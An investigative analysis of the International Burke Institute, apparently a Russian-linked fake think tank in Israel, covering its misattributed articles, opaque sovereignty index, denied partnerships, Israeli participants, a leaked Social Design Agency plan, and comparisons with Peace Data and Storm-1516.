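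The brief's three authors lost the credit for their work. The page listed Howell with a publication outside her field and a job she doesn't have, and a colleague who saw it might have wondered whether she was padding her CV. It also falsely attributed a staff member to the Migration Policy Institute.

Migration Policy Institute's *Copyright and Use Policy* allows other websites to use excerpts of fewer than 400 words if they link back to the original. It does not allow them to post whole publications or reuse anything without attribution. IBI would therefore have needed special permission to post the full brief, even if it had credited the three correct authors.

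### Samad's article on the China-Pakistan corridor

The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor is a programme of power plants, roads and other infrastructure in Pakistan, which China finances mostly through loans. Yunas Samad is an emeritus professor at the University of Bradford and a research fellow at LUMS, a university in Lahore. Samad (2025), in *The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor*, argues that the programme has disappointed because Pakistan's political and business elites never agreed on its purpose, the army dominated the decisions, and governments chose projects for political convenience instead of economic value. Cambridge University Press published the article online on 7 July 2025.

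IBI credited its copy to a University of Nottingham professor who specialises in South Asian politics. OpenAI does not name the professor, so outsiders can't check whether the professor's name resembles the real author's. The professor's field suggests that someone may instead have had the name on a list already and looked for an article to put under it. That would be more deliberate than confusing Hooper with Howell. But this is the only known case of its kind, and a careless person copying several articles about Pakistan at once could also have produced it.

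Whatever the cause, this false credit was much harder to spot than Howell's, because only someone who looked for the article itself would have found Samad's name.

The Nottingham professor may also have had more to lose than Howell, whose page was too absurd to do her much harm. A specialist who recognised Samad's article under the professor's name, on a website that called the professor an expert, could reasonably have suspected plagiarism. The article draws on Samad's interviews in Islamabad and Lahore between 2018 and 2024 with people directly involved in the programme, and on fieldwork in the port town of Gwadar. IBI's version made it look as if the professor had done this work and had publicly accused Pakistan's army of imposing its own plans. A scholar who needs visas and interviews in Pakistan might well object to being credited with that accusation, even if they agreed with it.

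Samad lost the credit for about six years of interviews. Šlerka reports that several IBI studies made their way into reputable media and academic texts. If any of the copied articles did too, the wrong people will have been credited there.

IBI was free to copy this article, unlike the migration brief. Samad published it under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone redistribute a work without asking, as long as they properly cite the original. IBI broke the licence only by crediting the wrong person. It could have posted all 25 pages under Samad's name with a proper citation, though the licence explicitly gives no permission to imply that he was connected with the institute.

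Neither article obviously helps Russia, and Samad's is unflattering about one of the best-known projects of China, a close Russian partner. The operators do not seem to have chosen the articles for their message. This supports OpenAI's view that the copied articles were there to make the site look legitimate, while the political content was in the country reports.

### The claim of full source attribution

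In the statement that The Jerusalem Post quotes, IBI claimed "full source attribution" for its library. The Migration Policy Institute's policy gives an idea of what that would involve in practice. The institute asks anyone who reuses its work to give the title, the authors, the institute's name, the original publication date and a web address.

When OpenAI found the migration article, it had the wrong author and a date nine months too late, and it listed the institute as Howell's employer. Even if the page linked to the original, this was not full attribution. The copy of Samad's article also failed to name the correct author.

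OpenAI gives the Samad case as an example and doesn't say how many others it found, so the two mistakes in 34 articles may not be the only ones. If they are, IBI could argue with some force that an error rate of about 6 percent is a poor record for a library but not proof of fraud. That argument would address only the authors' names, because a correct name wouldn't show that IBI had told readers where the text first appeared.

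IBI could have settled most of this by publishing a list of its articles with links to the originals. A librarian could compile one in a few days, and it would have been a better answer to Le Monde than the statement. The parts of the statement that the newspapers quote contain no such list.

### Invented authors on real research platforms

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that the operators also tried to launder their narratives into academia by placing fabricated research papers, with fictitious authors, on authentic platforms that host academic research. IBI's claim about its library does not excuse these papers, because they were on other organisations' platforms and had no real authors to credit.

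Meta does not name the platforms, give the number of papers or their titles and dates, or explain how it found out that the authors were fictitious. Brandt writes that the operators "attempted to seed" the papers, which leaves open whether any appeared online. Meta's own wording suggests that some did, and that the operators posted them to try to make the operation's ideas respectable.

Meta's case study gives figures only for its own services. The network it removed aimed mainly at France and was also active on Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X. About 200 accounts followed one or more of its Facebook Pages, and about 200 followed one or more of its Instagram accounts. The operators spent around $6,400 on advertisements, or at least $16 per follower. Another Russian network in the same report, aimed at Hungary, had about 15,200 followers and spent about $1,400. These figures don't show how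 many people saw the fabricated papers, and people could find a paper on a research platform without Facebook.

The invented authors may have been the same people as the invented analysts on Instagram. Meta calls those accounts "full-stack synthetic personas" because AI supplied both their faces and their background material, including research articles. Someone who looked up an analyst might then have found a paper by him, which would have been more reassuring than another social media profile. But Meta doesn't say that the authors and the analysts were the same, and the articles it mentions may not have been on a research platform.

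Getting a paper onto such a platform is not very difficult. Many host preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. APSA Preprints, the American Political Science Association's server, requires submissions to be scholarly in tone and method and written by their named authors. A fabricated paper by an invented author breaks the authorship rule, but a moderator might not notice if the paper sounded scholarly enough. A copied article would be riskier to submit, because searching for a few of its sentences could turn up the original.

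Other people have put large numbers of dubious papers on research platforms. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, examined almost 3,000 papers that five accounts had uploaded to ResearchGate, a social network for researchers. They suspected the accounts of working for services that boost scholars' citation counts. Many of the papers belonged to groups with identical reference lists and cited the same small set of authors unusually often. The study does not concern IBI, and the accounts apparently wanted citations rather than political influence. But if five accounts could upload thousands of papers, it would not have been hard for an influence operation to upload a few.

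One paper about IBI's index, *The Sovereignty Gap*, appeared on the political science association's server while the operation was running. Meta names neither the paper nor the server, so it is not clear that this was one of the fabricated papers. The abstract introduces the index as the paper's own contribution, so whoever wrote it was presumably close to the institute, but not necessarily fictitious. One of the real people in Israel who may have represented IBI could have submitted it.

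Invented authors may lead readers to trust research that nobody did, but unlike stolen names, they don't deprive a real scholar of credit or leave one to explain an embarrassing web page. A fabricated paper also has no original for investigators to find, unlike Samad's article.

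## The sovereignty index and the partners that denied involvement

IBI copied articles and falsely listed scholars as its experts, but it apparently did create the Burke Sovereignty Index itself. The institute said that the index combined statistics with expert ratings, and that more than 100 experts from 50 countries had worked on it. The hundreds of professors listed on its website appeared to support this claim.

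### What the index was supposed to measure

*The Burke Index* (2026), an article by an outside contributor to International Business Times, describes the index as a measure of how many decisions a state can make on its own, carry out, and stick to when other countries punish it for them. The index has 49 indicators, seven in each of seven areas. On trade, a state's score depends on whether it could replace a supplier within a reasonable time, and trading with other countries does not lower the score by itself.

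This is worth measuring. Germany bought more than half of its gas from Russia in 2021, and that dependence left it little choice in 2022. Political scientists have also long distinguished a state's legal independence from what it can do in practice. Robert Jackson's *Quasi-States* (1990), for example, is about former colonies that were legally independent but could do little in practice.

Most of the seven areas have familiar names, such as political, economic and military sovereignty. "Cognitive sovereignty" is less clear. The abstract of *The Sovereignty Gap*, the preprint about the index, lists it without a definition. The abstract also mentions "educational capacity", so the area may cover schools and universities. If it is about protecting citizens' minds from foreign manipulation, a covert influence operation was poorly placed to judge it. Either way, cognitive sovereignty is hard to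 distinguish from the informational and cultural kinds. If the three overlap, the index counts some of the same things more than once.

### What the published method leaves out

IBI's methodology page lists the indicators and data sources, and describes the combination of statistics and expert ratings. Šlerka found that it leaves out the individual expert answers and a detailed explanation of how the data become scores. An outsider would need both to check the ranking.

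The missing steps could make a large difference to a country's rank. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Greece vs. England* (2026) puts Britain's political sovereignty at about 77 out of 100, so IBI seems to score each area out of 100. Suppose the total is a plain average of the seven areas. If experts rate a country 20 points too high in the cultural, informational and cognitive areas, where hard statistics are scarce, its total rises by 60 divided by 7, or about 8.6 points. Nearly 200 countries have to fit on the scale, so the average gap between countries next to each other in the ranking can't be much more than half a point. The increase could therefore lift a country in the middle of the table by well over ten places without anyone outside IBI knowing.

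The number of experts is also small for the number of countries covered. If 100 people from 50 countries each rated their own country, there was an average of two experts per country, and about 150 countries had none. If they also rated other countries, IBI would need to explain who rated which ones. Avraham instead writes of "hundreds of specialists worldwide" in *When Small Countries Take Technical Sovereignty into Their Own Hands* (Foreign Policy Blogs, 2026). Both figures could be correct, since "more than 100" has no upper limit, but an institute that had run such a survey would know how many people answered it.

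IBI could have released the ratings without names. There can be good reasons to keep expert answers private, since someone who rates a dictatorship while living in it may need to stay anonymous, but IBI was already publishing the names and photographs of hundreds of experts.

Established indices also rely on expert opinion, but their publishers explain much more about their methods. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), a World Bank paper on its ratings of more than 200 economies, summarises the ratings' 35 data sources and the method of combining them. International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, explains how it builds its democracy indices from 155 indicators for 174 countries, which it deliberately doesn't combine into a single score. IBI combined seven very different areas into one ranking, using about a third as many indicators as International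 IDEA.

*The Sovereignty Gap* calls the index's scores "heuristic estimates" and "illustrative rather than externally replicated", and says that they are not cardinal measurements. On a cardinal scale, such as kilograms, the same difference always means the same amount. Without one, it isn't clear what an average of seven scores means, because ten extra points for culture need not make up for ten missing points for the military. One could still compare countries roughly within each area, but an overall ranking needs more than the preprint claims for its scores.

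A country's score also depends heavily on how sovereignty is defined. The *European Sovereignty Index*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), rates how much each EU country contributes to the sovereignty of Europe as a whole, in areas such as defence, health and technology. A country can do well in it by building up capacities that it shares with its neighbours. Under IBI's definition, the same country might lose points for handing decisions to Brussels. The *European Sovereignty Index* also has a political aim, and openly states that it is meant to help build European sovereignty. Unlike with IBI's index, readers know who wrote it and can allow for that aim.

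### Why the United States came first

OpenAI writes that the operation promoted the index to "praise Russia and denigrate Western countries", and Brandt describes it in almost the same words. Yet the ranking that Šlerka reports lists the United States as the most sovereign country in the world, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. The first place for the United States suggests that the index was not meant only to denigrate the West.

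Fourth is still a very good result for Russia, above every member of the European Union and every member of NATO except the United States. France and Britain rank lower despite having their own nuclear weapons. One could defend this, since Russia has a nuclear arsenal and plenty of energy, and does not depend on a stronger ally for its defence. But a country that relies on one supplier it can't replace is supposed to lose points, and since 2022 Russia has obtained most of its imported microelectronics from or through China. Without the details of the scoring, an outsider can't tell whether IBI took this into account.

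America's first place also suits the operation's message better than it seems to. According to Meta, the operators used the index to argue that certain countries were losing sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU. That argument depends on a powerful United States, because readers might have doubted that a weak and dependent country could take away so much of Germany's independence.

According to IBI's report on the United States, which OpenAI quotes, Donald Trump arrived in Beijing with "the No. 1 sovereignty index in the world" and then took steps that amounted to "a voluntary reduction in autonomy". *The Sovereignty Gap*, which uses the United States as one of its case studies, similarly finds that military and economic dominance cannot keep a country autonomous while its education, supply chains and political cohesion decline.

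IBI may also have wanted a believable table, since visitors would have been suspicious of one with Russia at the top. There is no public evidence of this, and the result can be explained without it, because almost any mixture of figures on wealth, weapons and technology would put the United States and China near the top.

OpenAI's description therefore fits what IBI wrote about the index much better than it fits the top four places. Those places alone don't show whether the whole ranking was slanted. To test that, someone would have to recalculate the scores from the statistics alone and check whether Russia and countries friendly to it did better with the experts' ratings included. The published method doesn't give enough detail to do this.

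### What the country reports added

The slant is much easier to see in the country reports, where IBI's writers explained what the numbers supposedly meant. In the report on Germany, they called for "real military sovereignty, not dependence on American bases". Germany does depend on the United States for much of its defence, so a fair index might well give it a low military score. But that score would be as good an argument for a larger German army or a common European defence as for the departure of American troops, which the Russian government would much prefer.

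The same report calls for a discussion of German identity "without taboos and hysteria". No statistic about Germany could show that the existing discussion is hysterical. This was a political opinion, but the index next to it made it look like a research finding.

The French report blamed the country's condition on Emmanuel Macron, "a manager who came to the Elysée Palace from the Rothschild Bank". Macron did work as an investment banker at Rothschild before he went into politics, so the description is roughly true, but an index of 49 indicators can't show that a president's former employer caused his country's decline. The Rothschild name has long featured in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which makes it a strange one to emphasize for an institute that presented itself as Israeli.

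The American report went further beyond the data. Most national statistics are published yearly or quarterly, so they could hardly have reflected a few days of diplomacy in Beijing. The judgement that Trump had given up some of his country's autonomy was the writer's own, but a reader might have taken it for a result because the sentence began with the ranking.

IBI could have scored every country honestly and still published the same reports by choosing which countries to write about and which explanations to give. A critic who checked only the ranking would have found the United States first and Switzerland third, and might have concluded that it was not pro-Russian.

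### The claimed partners

IBI also listed the United Nations, UNICEF, UNESCO, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the World Bank as partners. All five told The Insider that they had never worked with it.

Although the press office of such a large organisation might not know about a partnership, it is unlikely that five separately run organisations all overlooked one with the same small institute. One of the United Nations' tens of thousands of employees could have spoken at an IBI event, but that would not make the United Nations a partner. A partnership normally involves a signed agreement, and IBI could have answered the denials by publishing one.

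The partners' denials are also more complete than the scholars' denials. The Insider got an answer from every partner it names, while reporters have heard from only a handful of the hundreds of people listed as experts. If IBI had other partners, genuine or not, The Insider does not mention them.

IBI may have named the sources of its data as partners. According to Avraham's January article on Foreign Policy Blogs, the index uses national statistics and data from bodies such as the UN and the World Bank. SIPRI publishes well-known figures on military spending and arms transfers, which would be an obvious source for the military area, and UNESCO collects statistics on education and culture. If IBI did use their data this way, it treated these organisations much as it treated Susan Aaronson, by taking something they had published and then presenting them as colleagues.

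This is a guess, but it would explain why SIPRI, which is much less famous than the other four, was on the list. It would not excuse the claim of partnership. The World Bank lets anyone use most of its data with credit, so IBI could have named it as a source without asking. Calling it a partner suggested that somebody at the World Bank had looked at the index and thought it worth supporting.

### Where the index was cited

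Šlerka reports that the index and several IBI studies reached reputable media and academic texts. The index did appear in some established places, but the examples below come from outside contributors and a preprint server, not newsroom reporters or peer-reviewed journals.

| Where | When | What it contained | Listed experts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNS, a Jewish news agency, with a reprint in the *Jewish Exponent* | Late 2025 | Avraham's announcement of the index | Only Avraham, who calls herself an IBI expert |
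| Foreign Policy Blogs | 26 January 2026 | Avraham's comparison of Albania and Montenegro | None by name, only "hundreds of specialists" |
| Foreign Policy Blogs | 20 March 2026 | A comparison of Greece and the United Kingdom | None |
| The American Political Science Association's preprint server | 15 May 2026 | *The Sovereignty Gap* | None in the abstract, which refers to "structured expert assessment" |
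| International Business Times | 14 September 2026 | An explanation of the index and its method | None in the outline of the areas and indicators |

In the first example, Avraham wrote the opinion piece for JNS, which supplies articles to Jewish newspapers, and the *Jewish Exponent* in Philadelphia also ran it. Someone searching for the index would have found the same piece in two publications. Avraham stated her connection with IBI in the text, so readers of either version could take it into account.

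In January Avraham wrote about the index again, on a site for outside contributors that is separate from the magazine *Foreign Policy*. This time she referred to the institute as if from outside, and neither the article nor the biography under it mentions that she had called herself one of its experts. She presents Montenegro as a country that has handed part of its digital sovereignty to the EU, and Albania as one that has kept more control by experimenting on its own. She leaves out that Albania is also negotiating to join the EU. She gives no index score for either country, so she uses the index's vocabulary but no evidence from it.

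The article on Greece and the United Kingdom is more balanced. It concludes that both countries are partly dependent, Greece because it stayed in the euro and Britain because it left the EU. Apart from Britain's sovereignty index score of 77 out of 100, it uses ordinary economic and political figures, such as the fall in Greek GDP from €242 billion in 2008 to €179 billion in 2014. The argument would be nearly the same without the mentions of Burke, but they helped IBI by making its index look like a tool that analysts already used.

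International Business Times published its article 20 days after OpenAI's report. The article introduces IBI only as the developer of the index and links to the institute's website. The outlet labelled the text "Contributor Content", which normally means its own reporters did not write it, and the page contains an instruction to keep it out of Google News. A reader who arrived through a link could easily have missed both and remembered only that International Business Times had explained the Burke Index.

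Fortune quotes IBI's defence that citations by third parties do not prove cooperation. This defence does not apply to Avraham's articles, because she wrote the first of them as a member of the institute. It is also doubtful for the preprint, whose author was presumably close to IBI. For the Greek article and the one in International Business Times, no public evidence links the writers to IBI.

Šlerka also found IBI content on websites that imitated *Forbes* and *Rolling Stone* and had similar names. A careless reader, or a program that counts mentions, could have mistaken these sites for the real magazines.

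Genuine citations are also difficult to count because the organisation's name varies. Avraham's January article and the institute's own August statement both use "Burke International Institute", so a search for only one version of the name would miss some texts.

CRC says AI-generated summaries also pointed to IBI. A chatbot searching the web for a ranking of sovereign countries could find the index through any of these articles. If the chatbot left out the contributor label or the author's connection to IBI, the user would have less information for judging the ranking than someone who had read the original article.

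## The people who did work for the institute, and who ran it

IBI listed many people who had nothing to do with it, but it also had some real participants, most of them in Israel. Unlike people such as Polčák, they took part through their own actions, such as signing founding documents, publishing under the title of IBI expert or taking money to promote the institute.

Avraham counts as a participant by this test because she called herself an IBI expert in print. That does not show that she knew about any operators in Russia.

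Much of the reporting on the Israeli side appeared on 22 October 2026. VSquare published an investigation with the news site Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim, and The Insider published its own. CRC, which released a report the same day, writes that these came out "in tandem". The newsrooms may have shared material, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence.

### The founder and the non-profit

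VSquare, citing the founding documents, identifies the founder of the Israeli non-profit as Igor Kaminnyk, an Israeli citizen born in Odesa, Ukraine. There were probably other founders, since VSquare also writes of "founders", and *The Insider раскрыл подробности российской кампании дезинформации в Израиле* (2026), a summary of The Insider's investigation by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, calls Kaminnyk one of them.

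The non-profit's registered name is "The Burke International Institute", a variant that also appears in IBI's August statement, so the registered body and the website very likely belonged to the same organisation.

The Insider dates the registration to July 2025. VSquare's October 2026 article says only "In July", which could be read as July 2026. The accounts don't conflict, and of the two only The Insider gives a year, so July 2025 is the date to use. NEWSru.co.il also gives 2025, but took the year from The Insider.

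Someone in Israel registered the legal body in July 2025, when IBI's website was still a placeholder and the institute had published little, if anything. This makes it hard to see IBI as just a Russian website with a borrowed Israeli address. Had the registration come in July 2026, after IBI had been publishing for most of a year, it could have been an attempt to give a fake website some legal cover.

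Kaminnyk's role as a founder is documented, but what his contacts mean is much less certain. VSquare reports that the founders have close ties to a suspected Russian spy in an Estonian criminal case, and that he also acted as a front for the Russian administration. ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, a Ukrainian translation of the article, names him in its summary as Aleksei Martynov and says that the Estonian authorities suspected him of hostile intelligence activity.

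The suspicion is against Martynov, not Kaminnyk, and is well short of a conviction. Even a conviction would show only that IBI's founders knew a spy. Concluding that Martynov helped run the institute would also require evidence that he gave the founders money or instructions.

IBI now also has a named director, Roy Jankelowitz, whom CRC describes as newly appointed. On 29 October he published the statement that called the hacking of the website a crime and said the authorities had been told about it. He may have been appointed too recently to have had anything to do with the false listings. If IBI really did report the hacking, that counts slightly in favour of the people now in charge, since a front organisation would be taking a risk by inviting the Israeli police to look at its website.

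### Dor Moriah and the members of parliament

IBI's website asked for donations to an Israeli bank account. Le Monde found that Dor Moriah, a registered Israeli organisation that supports Russian-speaking immigrants, used the same account, as Bozhkova reported in August. Several people who publicly promoted IBI's material had come to Israel from Russia and attended Dor Moriah's events. NEWSru.co.il reports that Kaminnyk also has ties to Dor Moriah.

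A shared bank account is stronger evidence of a link than shared acquaintances. IBI used many people's names without asking, but it had no obvious reason to use another organisation's account number without permission, because the donations would have gone to that organisation. The arrangement may have been innocent, since established charities sometimes collect money for a new one that does not have its own account yet. But the two organisations would still have to know and trust each other, so Dor Moriah probably at least knew who was behind IBI in Israel. None of this shows that any of the money came from Russia.

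VSquare reports that the founder has also been lobbying members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The Insider found ties between IBI's leadership and Knesset members, rabbis and political activists. According to NEWSru.co.il's summary, the contacts with politicians went through Dor Moriah. Knesset members, including Amit Halevi, took part in Dor Moriah's events, and the organization helped create a movement led by a rabbi who works with Russian-speaking voters of the governing Likud party.

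The Insider cautions that politicians who took part in such events did not necessarily know of any connection to a Kremlin campaign, and NEWSru.co.il notes that the investigation offers no evidence that they did. In an election year, a politician has good reason to attend an event for Russian-speaking voters. Lobbying is also ordinary for a think tank. If IBI was a Russian front, the members of parliament were in much the same position as the listed scholars, because it could use their reputations without telling them what it was.

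### The journalist who said she took cash

VSquare reports that a journalist who spread IBI's material in Israeli media admitted receiving cash, then tried to take the admission back. According to ipress.ua's summary, she had said the cash was for spreading the material.

Her first statement is probably closer to the truth than the retraction, because people rarely invent a story about taking cash from an organisation they have publicised. But she may have misspoken, or the reporter may have misunderstood her, and a cash payment would leave no bank record to check.

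If she did take the money, that alone doesn't show where it came from or what she knew about the institute. Many organisations pay for publicity, and the usual objection is that the payments aren't disclosed to editors and readers. Her admission is also no evidence that anyone else who wrote about IBI took money.

NEWSru.co.il also describes a man who published interviews with Israeli politicians and experts in The Jerusalem Post and on the news site Walla. The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media-watch outlet, had found that Russian clients paid for the articles. The interviews were edited to bring out remarks that suited the Kremlin, sometimes leaving out criticism of Russia. The case has no known connection to IBI, but it makes paid promotion in genuine Israeli media more plausible, because Russian clients had apparently bought it before.

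### The plan for an institute in Israel

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow firm that Ilya Gambashidze founded in 2017, according to Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*. The US Treasury sanctioned it in March 2024, and the EU and Britain have also imposed sanctions. *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* quotes the American account that the firm's propaganda effort ran "under the direction and control" of Vladimir Putin's administration. The account specifically names Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff.

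The SDA is best known for Doppelgänger, a long-running campaign that imitates the websites of real news outlets. Lyndell and Aronov found that it has targeted Israel since at least early 2023. One fake Walla page had an address ending in "walla.com.co" instead of "walla.co.il". An earlier leak of SDA documents, which Shomrim also investigated, contained plans to open an office in Israel and influence elected officials.

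A later leak included the plan for an institute. Šlerka has the complete document and translates its title as "Project for an NGO/institute/think tank in Israel". Its metadata give a creation date of 28 December 2024. In it, SDA employees complain that Western media, opinion leaders and prominent social media users see no legitimate source behind Russian narratives. They thought the best remedy was a research centre in Israel, founded by Israeli citizens with degrees in political science. The centre could send its results to the main Western media and officially present materials "that could be cited further in publications of any level". The document also includes a marketing strategy for spreading the institute's output.

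This would have solved a problem with the fake news sites. A copy of Walla is useless once a reader notices the wrong address, but an institute with its own name and legal registration can be cited for years, including by people who don't know who funds it.

Newspapers covering the leak in May 2026 described the plan somewhat differently. Israel Hayom (2026) reported that the institute was to employ academics and intellectuals to shape public opinion in Israel. Charter 97's *Anti-Semitic Actions In Europe Were Financed By The Kremlin* (2026), a short article on a Belarusian news site, also describes Israeli society as the target. The passages Šlerka quotes are about Western media, which fits IBI's country reports better.

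| | What the SDA planned | What IBI did |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Israel, with offices in Haifa | Gave a mailing address in Tel Aviv |
| Founders | Three Israelis, with degrees in political science | Had at least one Israeli founder, Kaminnyk |
| Scholars | Employ academics and intellectuals | Listed hundreds, at least some of them without asking |
| Publications | Research that Western media could cite | Published copied articles, country reports and a sovereignty index |
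| Cost | $80,000 or $125,000 for the first six months, depending on the report | Unknown, apart from about $6,400 in advertising on Meta's services |

An Israeli address and an Israeli founder would fit almost any think tank in the country, and the aim of being cited is also common, so these similarities are weak evidence of a link. The biggest difference is that the SDA wanted to employ scholars, while IBI falsely listed them as its experts. Employing academics is slow and expensive, and many of them would have asked who was paying, whereas copying a name and a photograph costs almost nothing. If IBI did grow out of the plan, the false list may have been a cheap substitute for the staff the SDA had wanted.

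People around the SDA apparently did not object to using real names in this way. Israel Hayom reports that the leaked correspondence also covers attempts to offer speakers to Israeli media, apparently without the speakers' knowledge. The people whose articles the Russians wanted to promote included the American general Paul Vallely.

### From the plan to the website

OpenAI's finding about the ChatGPT accounts is still the best evidence of Russian involvement, because it concerns people who were promoting IBI and posting under its name. But OpenAI did not name any organisation behind them, and the case against the SDA depends mainly on the leaked plan.

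That plan is valuable evidence because reporters wrote about it before anyone had publicly connected IBI with Russia, so nobody can have adjusted it later to fit the accusations in OpenAI's report. In May 2026, Israel Hayom reported that there was no evidence the institute had ever been established. IBI's site was already online, with its index and its list of experts, and OpenAI's report came out three months later.

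VSquare dates the leak to May 2025. This is probably a mistake for May 2026, because Shomrim says the files include documents about the war in Iran, and Israel's first open war with Iran began only in June 2025. Someone registered IBI's domain in February 2025, before either date, so the people who set up the institute could not have taken the idea from the leak. They either had the idea themselves or got it from someone who knew of the plan.

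In the leaked chats, a person using the name "Immanuel Kant" sent the plan to Sofia Zakharova, who works in the Russian presidential administration and oversees propaganda projects associated with the SDA. The sender asked for about $80,000 for the first six months, plus around 3 million roubles ($36,000) a month for content, work with opinion leaders and living expenses. If the monthly payments also ran for six months, the total would have been close to $300,000. Israel Hayom's figure of $125,000 may come from a different version of the budget.

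The institute that "Kant" proposed may have become the International Burke Institute, but the fact that both names are those of philosophers is not evidence that it did.

A budget request does not show that anyone paid. VSquare's description of the exchange includes no reply from Zakharova approving it. She may not have had the authority to approve it alone. In another leaked conversation, quoted in a separate VSquare article, she wrote, "We're waiting for the go-ahead from SVK", using Kiriyenko's initials. Zakharova did not respond to a request for comment.

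"Kant" sent the file shortly before 19 January 2025, and someone registered ibi.institute about five weeks later, on 22 February. We would expect this order if somebody had approved the plan, but it isn't strong evidence on its own, since anyone can buy a domain in a few minutes for any reason.

However, if Avraham was right that the index took a year, work on it began around the time the SDA was drafting its plan, and it may have started as someone else's project. Her remark is weak evidence, because people who announce a new product often exaggerate how long they have worked on it.

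VSquare also found that fake accounts promoting IBI on TikTok, YouTube and X carried the same interviews with Western commentators as Doppelgänger's fake news sites. The accounts and the sites may have had the same supplier. However, anyone can copy an interview once it is online, so the evidence would be much stronger if the accounts had posted the recordings before they were published elsewhere.

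*Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog, translates another file from the leak, an SDA list of current and planned operations against France, Germany, Armenia and other countries. One is a fake think tank meant to pass as an independent research institute. If this is IBI, the SDA was treating it as its own project in 2026, long after the original proposal. But the description is general enough to fit a different institute, and the blog warns that the file is the agency's account of itself.

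That warning is sound. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a folder in which the SDA collected reposts of its fake stories, and even attempts to debunk them, to show to the presidential administration. An agency that presents debunkings of its stories as results may well claim credit for projects that other people ran.

### Whether the SDA ran the institute

Šlerka, who has read the whole plan, writes that there is no evidence that the SDA ran IBI, and that his newsroom found no overlap between their technical infrastructure. In his view, the plan shows that the idea of a fake think tank was circulating among professional propagandists.

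Two weeks later VSquare wrote that Šlerka's newsroom had "tied the project to" the SDA. This is hard to reconcile with his article, which VSquare had published in English. At best, VSquare meant that Šlerka had pointed out a resemblance, but someone who read only its summary would have thought he had established a connection. ipress.ua's Ukrainian translation repeated the sentence. VSquare had its own evidence in the shared interviews and the founders' reported ties to Martynov, so its case against the SDA is somewhat stronger than Šlerka's, and it should have presented that case as its own.

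The Insider also lists the creation of IBI among the activities of a Kremlin-linked operation, and CRC calls IBI an "SDA-linked fake think tank". Rotten Reliable News, the group that hacked the website, claimed that the SDA had built it so that Western media would cite it. The hackers had apparently gained administrator access, which might have shown them who was logging in, but without login records their claim adds little to the leaked plan.

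The lack of technical overlap is only weak evidence against the SDA's involvement in IBI. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by gnidaproject, reports that the leak includes screenshots of some of the agency's infrastructure, which can be compared with IBI's. But an agency that wanted to hide its role would have used separate servers and accounts. However, whoever ran IBI left a Russian-looking word in a report on Germany and mistook a food scientist for a migration expert, and people that careless might be expected to have left a technical trace too.

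At least two explanations fit both the plan and the lack of overlap. Zakharova's office could have liked the SDA's proposal and given it to another contractor. Or Kaminnyk and others in Israel could have started the institute themselves and then accepted Russian help with publicity, perhaps through people they already knew. In either case, the SDA would not have run IBI, although it had described something very similar.

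The SDA's plan for an institute of this kind, or a later version of that plan, most likely led to IBI. Coincidence is the least convincing explanation, because IBI appeared within two months of the plan, new think tanks are uncommon in Israel, and very few can have had accounts in Russia writing posts in their name. Whether the SDA's own employees then ran the institute is an open question. A payment record or an internal message that named IBI would do more to answer it than further similarities between the plan and the institute.

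## Four other influence campaigns compared

IBI listed scholars without asking them and filled its website mostly with copied articles. The other four campaigns sought credibility in different ways. Of the three Russian ones, Peace Data hired real writers, Storm-1516 stole journalists' names, and the news site RRN interviewed commentators. The Hanover Institute, which an American advertising firm ran for the Israeli government, published research without naming any researchers.

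### Peace Data's freelancers

Peace Data posed as a non-profit news organisation in 2020. It belonged to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had tried to influence the 2016 US election. More than 20 freelance journalists wrote for it without knowing who owned it. One of them, the New Zealander Laura Walters, later co-wrote an account of the operation, *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020).

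The supposed editors had social media profiles with AI-generated faces. They approached writers on Facebook, LinkedIn and the job site Guru, and offered to pay up to $250 per article through PayPal. One recruit in New York had just lost a hospitality job in the pandemic and hoped a column would be his break. Another was struggling to find work after moving to London.

These writers wrote their own articles, and the deception was about who had commissioned them and why. Peace Data's articles about the United States portrayed a country that made war abroad and suffered from racism at home, in order to turn left-wing voters away from Joe Biden. The editors encouraged some writers to change their angle, so a freelancer's article might differ slightly from what she would have written for another outlet.

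Hired writers could also help spread their articles. Peace Data asked some of them to share their work with their own followers and to persuade mainstream outlets they knew to republish it. Susan Aaronson, by contrast, could not have recommended IBI's copy of her article because she didn't know it existed.

The operation ended on 1 September 2020, when Facebook and Twitter announced that they had removed its accounts. Facebook had begun investigating after an FBI tip, and the freelancers seem to have learned the truth when the public did. Afterwards, Walters, who had received her commission in June, and others could describe how the recruitment had worked. Wanless and Walters quote an email that Peace Data's invented communications manager, "Alice Schultz", sent to one of the writers. No listed scholar is known to have produced a similar email from IBI.

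Peace Data recruited real writers but had few readers. About 14,000 people followed one or more of its accounts, and two thirds of the 323 articles checked had fewer than ten shares on social media. Some of the writers later asked to remain anonymous because they were worried about their careers. They had more to explain than Aaronson because they had agreed to work for the site and expected to be paid.

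### Storm-1516's stolen bylines

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian campaign that has spread invented scandals through fake news sites since 2023. The SGDSN, the French government's defence and security secretariat, believes a Russian intelligence service may be coordinating it. In 2025 the operators put the names and photographs of living journalists on some of these stories. According to The Insider's *Russian propaganda group Storm-1516 is using identities of real journalists*, the research group Gnida Project found at least four such cases in campaigns aimed at Moldova, France, Armenia and Germany.

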